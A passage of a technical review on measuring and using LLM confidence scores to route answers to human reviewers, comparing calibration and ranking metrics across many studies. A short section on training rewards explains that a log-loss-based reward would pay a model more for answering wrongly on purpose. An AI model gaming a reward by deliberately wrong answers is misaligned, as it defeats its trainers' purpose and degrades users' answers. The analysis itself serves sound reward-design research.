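DeepSeek-R1 has a better BAS than GPT-oss entirely because it is more accurate. GPT-oss has a better BAS than Llama 3.3, despite answering fewer questions correctly, because it loses much less through overconfidence.

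Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium have nearly the same accuracy, ECE and AURC (0.75 and 0.74). Their BAS values are far apart because more of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence close to 1. This difference matters to a team with a high confidence threshold. Log loss would show it too, and the researchers found that it was highly correlated with BAS across models and benchmarks.

BAS also depends on where confidence is capped, as log loss does. The researchers capped it at 0.9999, so a wrong answer at full confidence scores −8.2. Phi-4 had the lowest BAS in the study, −6.52, on AIME, where it solved 15% of the 60 problems. With a cap of 0.999, no model with that accuracy could have scored below about −5.0.

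When the researchers prompted Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities and kept the most probable one, its BAS on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Its accuracy and AURC hardly changed, so the improvement came from lower confidence rather than from a better ranking.

Recalibration had a similar effect. Isotonic regression on 1,000 labelled answers brought the BAS of five models to between 0.00 and 0.03. For GPT-oss, 50 labelled answers worked as well as 1,000. But a constant confidence equal to each model's accuracy would have done about as well, scoring between 0.004 and 0.021. Recalibration removed the overconfidence, but the resulting confidence scores barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Llama's AURC is consistent with this. It was 0.75, only slightly better than the 0.81 or so expected from a random ranking, which equals Llama's error rate.

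### Three sources of confidence on TriviaQA

The tests by Estienne and colleagues compare sources of confidence rather than models. They used 455 TriviaQA questions and graded the answers by hand, because automatic grading had often been wrong. Four LLMs answered the questions, and each provided three confidence scores: the probability of the whole answer, P(True) and a stated number. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the four:

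| Measure | Answer probability | P(True) | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.813 | 0.743 |
| ECE | 0.066 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| AURC | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| ECUAS, n = 0 | 0.213 | 0.449 | 0.503 |
| ECUAS, n = 1 | 0.121 | 0.117 | 0.113 |

Each source is best on at least one measure. The answer probability has the highest AUROC and by far the lowest cost when n is 0, so it avoided most of the very confident errors. The stated number has the lowest ECE and the lowest cost when n is 1.

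At n = 1, the stated number leads P(True) by only 0.004, which is too little to rely on. Asking for a number slightly changed the model's answers, and the error rate was 0.059 against 0.064, or about two fewer errors among 455 answers. That difference of 0.005 is larger than the lead, so the stated confidence was no better than P(True). The answer probability's lead at n = 0 is much larger and doesn't depend on a few gradings in this way, although a handful of errors at very high confidence can still change that score a lot.

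The best source of confidence also varied between models, so a team can't choose one based on another model's results. P(True) had the lowest cost at both n = 0 and n = 1 for Ministral 3 8B, another small open model, while the answer probability had the lowest for Qwen3.5 9B.

### Training a model on the combined score

Reinforcement learning often trains LLMs with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model had good reason to give. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) has the model state a confidence r with its answer and subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward, a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one earns −r².

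This reward equals 1 minus ECUAS with n = 1, so maximising one is the same as minimising the other. BAS has the same relation to ECUAS with n = 0.

Damani and colleagues prove that the reward encourages both correct answers and honest confidence. For any given answer, the best confidence to report is the probability q that it is correct, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the model gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

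Log loss doesn't work in place of the Brier penalty. With honest confidence, the expected reward would be

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn −0.19 on average, and the average stays negative until that chance reaches about 65%. Below that threshold, the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose.

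The researchers' proof covers any proper score with a limited penalty, provided correctness has enough weight. BAS would also pass the test, although its penalty has no limit. Its expected value under honest confidence is q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which rises from 0 as q increases. This happens because BAS reflects a total cost, and a better answer always lowers that cost for someone who uses honest confidence. Wu and colleagues use BAS only for evaluation, so whether it would train a model well remains an open question.

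The main RLCR experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. The researchers removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure. The last column of the table is the error rate plus the Brier score, which is ECUAS with n = 1.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | ECUAS, n = 1 |
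|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Training with RLCR produced accuracy about one point lower than training with the correctness reward, but the model's stated confidence was moderately good for ranking answers instead of useless, and it was almost perfectly calibrated. Using a separate model to predict correctness gave about the same combined score, but this requires training and running another LLM of the same size.

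The result is less clear for a team with a review quota. For the model trained only on correctness, the average token probability of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. This token probability had an ECE of 0.36, but recalibration could correct that without retraining the LLM.

On six other question sets, RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.68 and an average accuracy of 56.2%, compared with 0.50 and 53.9% for the correctness reward. Its ECE was 0.21, less than half the correctness reward's 0.46 but still too high for a team to use its confidence scores directly as probabilities.

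Yu and colleagues trained three other small models with RLCR and tested them on four question sets. The trained models had average AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.74 to 0.79 for the same models before training when confidence came from the agreement between sampled answers. RLCR had the lower ECE for all three models. These comparisons mix the effect of training with the effect of the confidence source, and sampling needs several answers per question. They still suggest that a team with a quota should test agreement between samples before it trains a model to state its confidence.

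In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) train stated confidence with a reward based on the logarithmic score. When Yu and colleagues tested this method, it lowered a Mistral model's average accuracy from 43% to 29%. The model's accuracy on HotpotQA, the training set, stayed the same, so deliberate wrong answers probably don't explain the drop. The other two models lost three points or less.

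### Should a score for triage include calibration?

AUGRC and ECUAS each combine answers and confidence in one score, but they treat calibration differently. Traub and colleagues, who proposed AUGRC, argue that the Brier score and log loss dilute the focus on ranking by also measuring calibration. They also require a score to improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. The Brier score fails this requirement on the ten answers, where signal B has the same accuracy as signal A and a perfect ranking but a worse score.

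Estienne and colleagues call it "a major flaw" that AURC and its variants ignore calibration, because people can't easily interpret scores that don't match the probability of being correct. In one of their tests, recalibrating the image classifier VGG19 on photographs from 100 categories cut its ECE from 0.197 to 0.044. ECUAS with n = 0, scaled so that a system that ignores the image scores 1, fell from 0.97 to 0.50. AURC rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.092, so someone who looked only at AURC would have concluded that recalibration did harm.

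Each group accepts part of the other's argument. ECUAS assumes that users compare the stated probability with their costs. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that ECUAS may not suit users who find their rejection threshold by testing on data and don't need to interpret the scores. Traub and colleagues leave settings where calibrated scores matter to future work.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how people will use the scores. Poor calibration leads to bad decisions when users rely on the stated confidence to weigh the harm of an error against the effort of a review, but not when they review a fixed quota of answers or use a threshold tuned on labelled answers.

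On the ten answers, recalibrating first removes the conflict:

| Signal | AUGRC | ECUAS (n = 1), raw | ECUAS (n = 1), recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| B | 0.045 | 0.571 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.110 | 0.484 | 0.483 |

Before recalibration, ECUAS ranks B last and AUGRC ranks it first. Afterwards, both rank the signals B, C, A. The mapping again uses the labels of the same ten answers, so the estimate of B's improvement is optimistic. Tuning a threshold and fitting a mapping both require labelled answers, but a tuned threshold works for only one review cost. With a good mapping, each user can apply a different cost to the same scores.

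## How well does confidence work when people review the answers?

Real reviewers miss some errors and sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one, and some errors do far more harm than others. The cost model for choosing a threshold left all this out. With these factors included, the value of reviewing one answer is

e × h × s − (1 − e) × t × g − c,

where

- e is the probability that the answer is wrong
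- h is the harm if the error reaches the user
- s is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer
- t is the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct one
- g is the harm from overturning it
- c is the cost of the reviewer's time.

Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer about a drug dose and 60% confident in its answer about a clinic's opening hours, and both figures match the true probabilities. A wrong dose has a harm of 10, wrong opening hours have a harm of 1, and the effort of a review counts as 0.1 on the same scale. If the reviewer corrects every error, checking the dose has a net benefit of 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.9, and checking the opening hours has a net benefit of 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3. Reviewers should therefore check the dose first, but a queue that starts with the least confident answer puts it second.

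Suppose reviewers correct 80% of wrong answers and overturn 5% of correct ones, and overturning a correct answer does as much harm as missing an error. Reviewing the dose is then worth 0.8 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.25, and reviewing the other answer is worth 0.32 − 0.03 − 0.1 = 0.19. If reviewers overturn 8% of correct answers, reviewing the dose is worth 0.8 − 0.72 − 0.1 = −0.02, so skipping it is better. This happens because the dose is nine times as likely to be right as wrong, so even a low rate of overturning correct answers can cancel the benefit of catching errors.

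This limits which answers are worth reviewing, even when the reviewer's time is free. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, a review helps only when e × s is greater than (1 − e) × t. For reviewers who correct 80% of errors and overturn 5% of correct answers, e must be above 5.9%, so reviewing answers with more than about 94% confidence would do more harm than good.

### Weighting errors by harm

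AUROC and the Brier score evaluate only the estimate of e. To take harm into account, an evaluator can give each answer a weight:

- Harm-weighted recall at K is the share of the total harm from all errors that lies in the K reviewed answers.
- Harm-weighted AUROC compares a random correct answer with a wrong answer drawn in proportion to its harm.
- The harm-weighted Brier score multiplies each squared difference by the answer's weight and divides the total by the sum of the weights.

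On the ten answers from the earlier example, signal C gives two errors a score of 0.5 and one error a score of 0.8. If the error at 0.8 has a weight of 10 and the other nine answers each have a weight of 1, the total harm is 12.

| Signal | AUROC | Weighted AUROC | Brier score | Weighted Brier score | Harm found in three reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 3.6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.271 | 0.57 | 12 |
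| C | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.184 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

C beats A on both measures without weights but loses on both with them, because its most harmful error is among its most confident answers. Reviewing three answers under C never includes that error, while reviewing three at random under A includes it 30% of the time.

The weight has to be the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If only errors carried a weight of h, the expected Brier penalty for reporting confidence r in an answer with probability q of being correct would be q(1 − r)² + h(1 − q)r². This is smallest at r = q/(q + h(1 − q)), so the score would no longer be proper. For an answer with a 90% chance of being correct and a harm of 10, the best confidence to report would be 47%.

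Harm also changes the review rules. If reviewers make no mistakes, a quota queue should sort answers by e × h. A threshold rule should send an answer to review if its confidence is below 1 − c/h, which is 0.99 for the dose and 0.9 for the opening hours.

Park and colleagues tested a queue that multiplies the estimated risk of each answer by its harm and by how easily a reviewer could repair it. This queue left nearly as many errors unreviewed as a queue sorted by risk alone, but fewer errors remained after repairs. But the harm-weighted share of unreviewed errors rose from 55% to 67%. In one run, the new queue sent reviewers 93% of the wrong numbers, which had a harm of 1, but only 38% of the wrong conclusions, which had a harm of 3. It sent none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding.

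Despite that increase, the new queue removed more harm than the risk queue. The harm-weighted share doesn't reflect this because it counts an error as harmless once a reviewer sees it, even if the reviewer can't fix it. Under the benchmark's rules, reviewers could repair about 102 errors with the new queue and 43 with the risk queue. Every repairable error had a harm of 1 or 2, so the new queue removed at least 102 units of harm and the risk queue at most 86.

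The result depends on how well a team can predict which errors are repairable. Park and colleagues set the repairability values by hand for each type of error. When they raised these values by 0.2, the new queue's advantage disappeared. It left 88.8% of errors after repairs, compared with 88.1% for the risk queue.

Another way to include harm is to ask a model how much each item matters. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (2026) scores tweets using six yes/no questions and forwards those that reach a threshold. The small model Gemma 3 scored 1,651 tweets about urgent needs, and its results were compared with GPT-4o scores that people had validated. At a threshold of 4, Gemma 3 forwarded 97 tweets, including 16 of the 18 that reached the threshold under the GPT-4o scores. At a threshold of 3, it forwarded 642, including 151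 of 159. These scores estimate importance rather than the probability of an error, so a team that wants to check labels needs both.

### How many errors a quota catches

Dela Cruz and colleagues used stated confidence to choose 20% of tweet labels for review. One task was to decide whether a tweet was useful for humanitarian aid (six disasters, 500 tweets each), and the other was to sort tweets into five types of information (ten disasters, 300 tweets each). They report effective accuracy, which is the accuracy of all the labels after a reviewer has corrected the chosen ones. Comparing this with the accuracy before review gives the share of errors caught. Reviewing a random 20% of the labels would catch 20% of the errors on average.

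| Model | Errors caught, useful or not | Errors caught, type of information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 35–39% |

These shares are approximate because they come from rounded accuracies. Mistral has a range because the paper gives two different results for two of the disasters. Llama beat random selection only narrowly, and its effective accuracy matched random selection's to two decimals for four of the sixteen disasters.

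Review guided by GPT-4o's confidence caught the largest share of errors, but GPT-4o mini's labels were more accurate after review on the first task. GPT-4o mini's average accuracy rose from 83% to 90%, while GPT-4o's rose from 74% to 87%. Reviewed labels can still be less accurate than giving every tweet the most common label. This happened with all four models for an earthquake in California, where 84% of the tweets belonged to one class.

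Dela Cruz and colleagues don't report AUROC or Brier scores, so their results can't show whether a better score on either measure was associated with catching more errors. No disaster manager took part, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer corrects every wrong label. The researchers acknowledge that this probably makes their estimates too optimistic.

For tweets about wildfires in Greece, review raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 93% to 96%. The reviewer therefore corrected about 3 of every 20 flagged labels, and the model already had the other 17 right. A manager who labelled 85% of the flagged tweets correctly would have left overall accuracy at 93%. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the flagged answers.

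The researchers also tried giving a model a list of labelled tweets and asking it to pick the ones to check. With lists of 50, GPT-4o caught about 61% of the errors on the first task, more than it did with separate confidence scores, but only 56% on the second. This method was faster, taking Llama about 3 seconds for 100 tweets instead of 18. But the models picked different tweets when the order of the list changed, and some returned the wrong number of tweets or altered the identifiers.

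In the FinQA test on company filings, Wang compared queues at several quotas. At a 20% quota, the classifier trained on internal activations caught 12.0 percentage points more of Gemma-2-9B's errors than P(True) did (interval 7.6 to 16.6 points). For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier only matched a combination of scores based on the model's outputs. Wang also tried splitting the quota between answers whose outputs were visibly uncertain and answers the classifier flagged, but this did not reliably beat using the classifier alone.

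### How many grades can go out unchecked?

Schools could use confidence to decide which automated grades a teacher should check. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) had seven LLMs judge whether students' answers met a grading criterion. The answers covered chemistry (RiceChem), general science (SciEntsBank) and electronics (Beetle). The researchers measured coverage at a 10% error rate as well as AUROC and the Brier score. The table shows averages over the four larger models:

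| Data set | Confidence | AUROC | Brier score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Stated number | 0.612 | 0.209 | 3.8% |
| RiceChem | Token probability | 0.644 | 0.252 | 0.0% |
| SciEntsBank | Stated number | 0.639 | 0.183 | 31.0% |
| SciEntsBank | Token probability | 0.657 | 0.216 | 19.8% |
| Beetle | Stated number | 0.635 | 0.213 | 16.6% |
| Beetle | Token probability | 0.618 | 0.264 | 1.2% |

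The source with the better Brier score had higher coverage on all three data sets, while the source with the higher AUROC had lower coverage on two of them. However, the Brier score did not reliably predict coverage for the three smaller models. On Beetle, token probability had a slightly better Brier score than the stated number (0.266 against 0.271) but much lower coverage (0.1% against 3.4%).

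The averages can hide differences between models, so comparing two models with almost equal accuracy is clearer. On SciEntsBank, GPT-OSS-120B graded 79.1% of the answers correctly and Llama-3.3-70B graded 79.0% correctly.

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.656 | 0.602 |
| Brier score | 0.162 | 0.173 |
| ECE | 0.081 | 0.117 |
| Coverage at a 5% error rate | 11.5% | 19.5% |

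GPT-OSS-120B is better on all three standard measures, but a school with a 5% limit could leave more of Llama's grades unchecked. With such a strict limit, coverage depends on the most confident grades, while the standard measures are calculated from all of them. With either model, teachers would have to check at least 80% of the grades.

The third source of confidence, agreement between five sampled grades, gave average coverage of at most 0.4% in every group. All five samples agreed on 89.5% of the grades, so any threshold would accept either nearly everything or very little.

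*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) got better results on part of SciEntsBank by adding information about the students' answers. The researchers grouped similar answers and measured how mixed the human grades were in each group. If similar answers had received different grades, a new answer like them was probably hard to grade. They used 10% of the 4,562 answers to train a classifier that combined this measure with the answer's length and three confidence scores from GPT-OSS-20B, then tested it on the rest.

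Without review, 70.4% of the grades were correct. After the researchers removed the 40% with the lowest combined confidence, about 90% of the remaining grades were correct. At these rates, 1,000 grades would include 296 errors, and teachers who checked the 400 grades with the lowest confidence would find about 236 of them (80%). If they checked 400 grades at random, they would find about 118.

| Confidence | Brier score | ECE |
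|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Token probability | 0.218 | 0.096 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| Combined, without grade mixture | 0.172 | 0.066 |
| Combined, with grade mixture | 0.138 | 0.044 |

The combined score with grade mixture also had the highest AUROC and the best accuracy–rejection curve, while token probability had the lowest AUROC and barely improved accuracy. In this study, better AUROC and Brier scores went with better triage. A school choosing by ECE would have picked agreement between samples, which separated right grades from wrong ones less well than either combined score.

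An overall error rate is a poor target when the cases that matter are rare. If 2% of crash reports involve alcohol, a model that never flags alcohol is 98% accurate without any review. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which extracts facts from police crash reports, instead calculates how many flagged records people must check for 90% of the flags to be correct. For all nine variables that the study could compare, this number was lower when correctness was judged against human labels than against the existing database entries.

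### When the second reader is another model

A system can also send uncertain cases to a more expensive model. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested this on 1,200 conversations from the maths assessments of Khan Academy, an education platform, in which a chatbot asked students to explain their reasoning. Three experts had made 2,100 decisions about whether students showed they understood a concept. For each decision, a small LLM gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and a larger LLM from the same company replaced the verdict if the confidence was below a threshold. Because no person reviewed the uncertain cases, the study doesn't show how many errors a teacher would correct.

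The study measures agreement with the experts by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Small model | AUROC | Decisions passed on | Kappa alone | Kappa of the pair | Kappa of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

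The Claude pair cost 76% less than using the larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, for everything. Its kappa was 0.017 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The Gemini pair cost 81% less than using its larger model for everything, but its kappa was 0.026 lower, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal is the bottleneck. The evidence is limited because the study has only three pairs, which also differ in accuracy and in how many decisions they pass on. Claude Haiku had the highest AUROC but gained the least from the second reader, partly because it had fewer errors to correct. The study doesn't report Brier scores.

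The weaker ranking and the wide accuracy gap between the two GPT models are more likely reasons for GPT-5.4 nano's 47% rate than confidence that is too low, which is Burleigh's explanation. The study chose each threshold using labelled decisions, so a lower threshold would have corrected for scores that were simply too low throughout.

The decisions that Claude Haiku passed on were also hard for Claude Opus. On those 139 decisions, Haiku's kappa was 0.211 and Opus's was only 0.471. People would probably find them hard too. Haiku's average confidence was 0.91 when all three experts agreed and 0.83 when one disagreed with the other two. In a split decision, an expert chosen at random from the three disagrees with the majority a third of the time. Routing low-confidence cases to reviewers can therefore give them the cases in which they make the most mistakes.

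Passing cases to reviewers doesn't always reduce the number of errors left. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested a fact-checking agent that could label a claim "uncertain". The agent withheld a verdict on 6 of 95 claims and got two of the other 89 wrong (97.8% accuracy). A simpler system with web search answered all 95 claims and also made two errors, so the six deferrals would have created work for reviewers without leaving fewer errors.

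The simpler system also had the better Brier score (0.021 against 0.039) and the better AURC, so a better Brier score went with better triage here. But the evaluation scored each deferred claim as a 50% probability of being true. Those six claims account for 0.016 of the agent's Brier score, nearly as much as the 0.018 gap between the two systems. Each system also made only two errors, too few to rank them reliably.

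### Measuring people and models together

The joint accuracy of the model and reviewers is the model's accuracy plus the share of answers that reviewers correct, minus the share they wrongly overturn. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right and reviewers check 200, of which 100 are wrong. If they correct 80 errors and overturn 5 correct answers, the joint accuracy is 87.5%, and each review adds 0.375 correct answers on average. A perfect reviewer would raise accuracy to 90%.

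Before LLMs became common, *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced joint measures for content moderators who can review only a limited number of comments. Many platforms sent moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. But if a comment has a 98% chance of being toxic, the model has very likely judged it correctly, and a moderator's time is better spent on one with a 50% chance.

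In a benchmark of toxicity classifiers, sending moderators the most uncertain comments consistently worked better than sending them the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The choice of review strategy made a large difference to the combined performance of classifier and moderators. This result compares ways of ordering the queue, so it doesn't show that a classifier with a better AUROC or Brier score helps moderators more.

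In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues proposed CoDoC, which uses a diagnostic AI's confidence to decide whether to rely on the AI or on clinicians. It learns when to rely on each from past cases in which both gave an opinion. On data from a UK breast cancer screening programme, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar approach for judging how far liver disease has progressed. The system reduced the cases that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at detecting early disease. These systems classify images, so the percentages don't carry over to LLM answers.

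The principle applies to LLMs. Suppose a model is right on 80% of legal questions and 80% of tax questions, while reviewers are right on 95% of the legal questions and 75% of the tax questions. Letting reviewers decide would raise accuracy on legal questions by 15 percentage points and lower it on tax questions by 5. AUROC and the Brier score can't show this because they don't measure the reviewers' accuracy.

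### Should reviewers see the confidence score?

The LLM experiments above used reference labels or a larger model in place of a human reviewer, so they don't show how people react to a confidence score next to the answer. The liver study warns that showing AI results directly to radiologists can bias them without their noticing, and that senior radiologists may trust their own judgement more than the AI. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial in which clinicians worked with an AI system on diagnoses, also discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It suggests that poor collaboration between people and AI may limit the use of AI in diagnosis, given how well current LLMs perform alone.

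In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested displayed confidence directly, though with a classifier rather than an LLM. They asked people to predict incomes with the classifier's help. Showing its confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge that the model lacks.

Displaying a score can make some reviews more valuable even if it makes reviewers more passive. Suppose it lowers the share of errors they correct from 80% to 50%, but also lowers the share of correct answers they overturn from 5% to 1%. The value of reviewing the drug dose, with its 10% risk of error, would rise from 0.25 to 0.31, while the value of reviewing the opening hours, with a 40% risk, would fall from 0.19 to 0.09.

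A team can test whether confidence scores help reviewers by randomly splitting the reviewers into two groups, giving both groups the same flagged answers, and showing the scores to only one group. The team should count corrected errors and wrongly overturned answers separately for each level of risk, because a single accuracy figure could hide a gain on low-risk answers and a loss on high-risk ones.

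## What can make the measured values misleading?

A team can choose the right measure for its review rule and still get a misleading value. The labels may be wrong or missing, many answers may share one score, the test set may contain too few errors, or the task may have changed since the team set its threshold.

### Graders that make mistakes

Most tests of LLM confidence use a program to mark the answers, because marking thousands by hand takes too long. If the program makes mistakes at random, AUROC moves towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. A formula from Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, simplifies to

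measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Grading errors can make a more accurate model's confidence look worse than a less accurate model's, even when both have the same true AUROC. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.8 and the grader gets a random 5% of its verdicts wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. The grader marks 95 of those errors as wrong, along with 45 of the 900 correct answers, so nearly a third of the answers marked wrong are correct. The measured AUROC falls to 0.70. For a model that is right 70% of the time, it falls only to 0.76.

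When two confidence signals score the same answers, random mistakes by the grader shrink both AUROCs by the same factor, so the better signal stays ahead on average. The order can change if the grader's mistakes depend on something that also affects the confidence score, such as answer length.

ROUGE-L, a common grader, finds the longest series of words that the answer and a reference share in the same order. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer that matches with the share of the reference that matches. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words don't match. Several published evaluations require at least 0.5, so they would count the full sentence as wrong. Longer answers also tend to have a lower probability as a whole.

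Suppose 35 of 50 short answers and 35 of 50 long answers are correct, and a signal gives short answers higher confidence. Its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks 20 of the 35 correct long answers as wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.70. A second signal has a true AUROC of 0.75 and doesn't depend on length. By the formula above, its measured AUROC falls to 0.65, so it ranks below the uninformative first signal.

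Santilli and colleagues found this effect in tests with seven graders, four question sets, four small LLMs and eight confidence methods. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Answer length, which they included as a baseline, was competitive with real confidence methods under graders that compare wording or embeddings, but it ranked last when another LLM judged the answers.

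People then marked 450 answers, with four annotators for each, and the LLM judges agreed with them best. This evidence comes from one model's answers to short factual questions, so the researchers recommend checking a judge against people before using it on a new task. They also warn against using the same LLM to judge the answers and to supply the confidence, because the judgments and the confidence may then share mistakes.

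### Choosing the grader to suit the method

Researchers can also make their own method look good by choosing a grader that favours it. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) picked the most favourable grader for each method and counted how often the method then ranked in the top three. They compared this with using an average over several LLM judges.

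| Source of confidence | Top three, average of judges | Top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Average token probability (perplexity) | 13% | 44% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |

Answer length ranked in the top three in 31% of the tests even with the average of judges, but it ranked last under LLM judges in the other study. Length may really indicate errors on some question sets, or the judges may share a bias.

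Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately for several judges that use different models and prompts, then averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten added little. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges make. Exact tests, such as running code against unit tests, avoid this problem where available.

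Random grading mistakes affect some measures more than others. A correct answer that the grader marks wrong can dominate AURC if it is among the most confident answers. A team can look for such cases by having people check the confident "errors" first. It should also have them check a random sample, because correcting only the mistakes that make a confidence signal look worse would bias the evaluation in that signal's favour.

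### Few distinct values

LLMs that state their confidence as a number use very few different values. In the Amazon study *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B classify 872 film review excerpts from the SST-2 data set as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% more than half the time.

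With eight distinct confidence values, a threshold can produce at most eight different groups of accepted answers. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. A team that needed 98% accuracy would have to review another 16% of the answers because the first threshold fell a tenth of a point short.

Counting the distinct probabilities a model gives can overstate the number of usable thresholds. In a yes/no task, a "yes" with 90% confidence and a "no" with 90% confidence correspond to different probabilities of "yes", but they fall on the same side of any confidence threshold. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* describes a case in which GPT-4o-mini's four probabilities gave only two usable levels of confidence. Combining ten queries in a trained classifier raised the median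 number of levels from 6 to 228 and cut the share of answers at the most common level from 58% to 3%. More levels give a team more thresholds to choose from, but they may not improve the ranking. The single stated number had the better AURC in 12 of 25 tests, and the combination did in 10.

Ties also leave gaps in the accuracy–rejection curve, and the area under it depends on how the evaluator fills them. One method joins the known points with straight lines. The stepwise method keeps accuracy constant until the next threshold that the scores allow. By convention, accuracy is 1 when people reject everything. On the ten-answer example, the areas are as follows:

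| Signal | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.955 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.857 | 0.78 |

Signal A gives every answer the same score, so its curve has only two points. Accuracy is 0.7 when nothing is rejected and, by convention, 1 when everything is. A straight line between these points makes accuracy appear to rise steadily as more answers are rejected, although A's scores can't help choose which answers to reject. This makes A look almost as good as C.

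Joining the measured points with straight lines is correct for the ROC curve but gives wrong values on the accuracy–rejection curve, mainly in the last segment, where only the most confident group remains. If reviewers reject more of that group at random, the accuracy of the rest stays the same on average, while the straight line rises to 1.

In the Amazon study, the choice changed the order of five confidence methods for Qwen3-32B. The areas are averages over four classification data sets:

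| Source of confidence | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated number | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated numbers for two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average stated number over four samples | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Random confidence had a stepwise area of 0.652, which should be close to the model's accuracy. A constant confidence would therefore score about 0.83 if the curve's points were joined by straight lines, higher than any of the five methods.

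The stepwise curve, which Merdjanovska and colleagues call the correct one, is correct for a fixed threshold. But a team with a quota can review part of a tied group in random order, and the curve should then average over the possible orders, as in the earlier risk–coverage tables.

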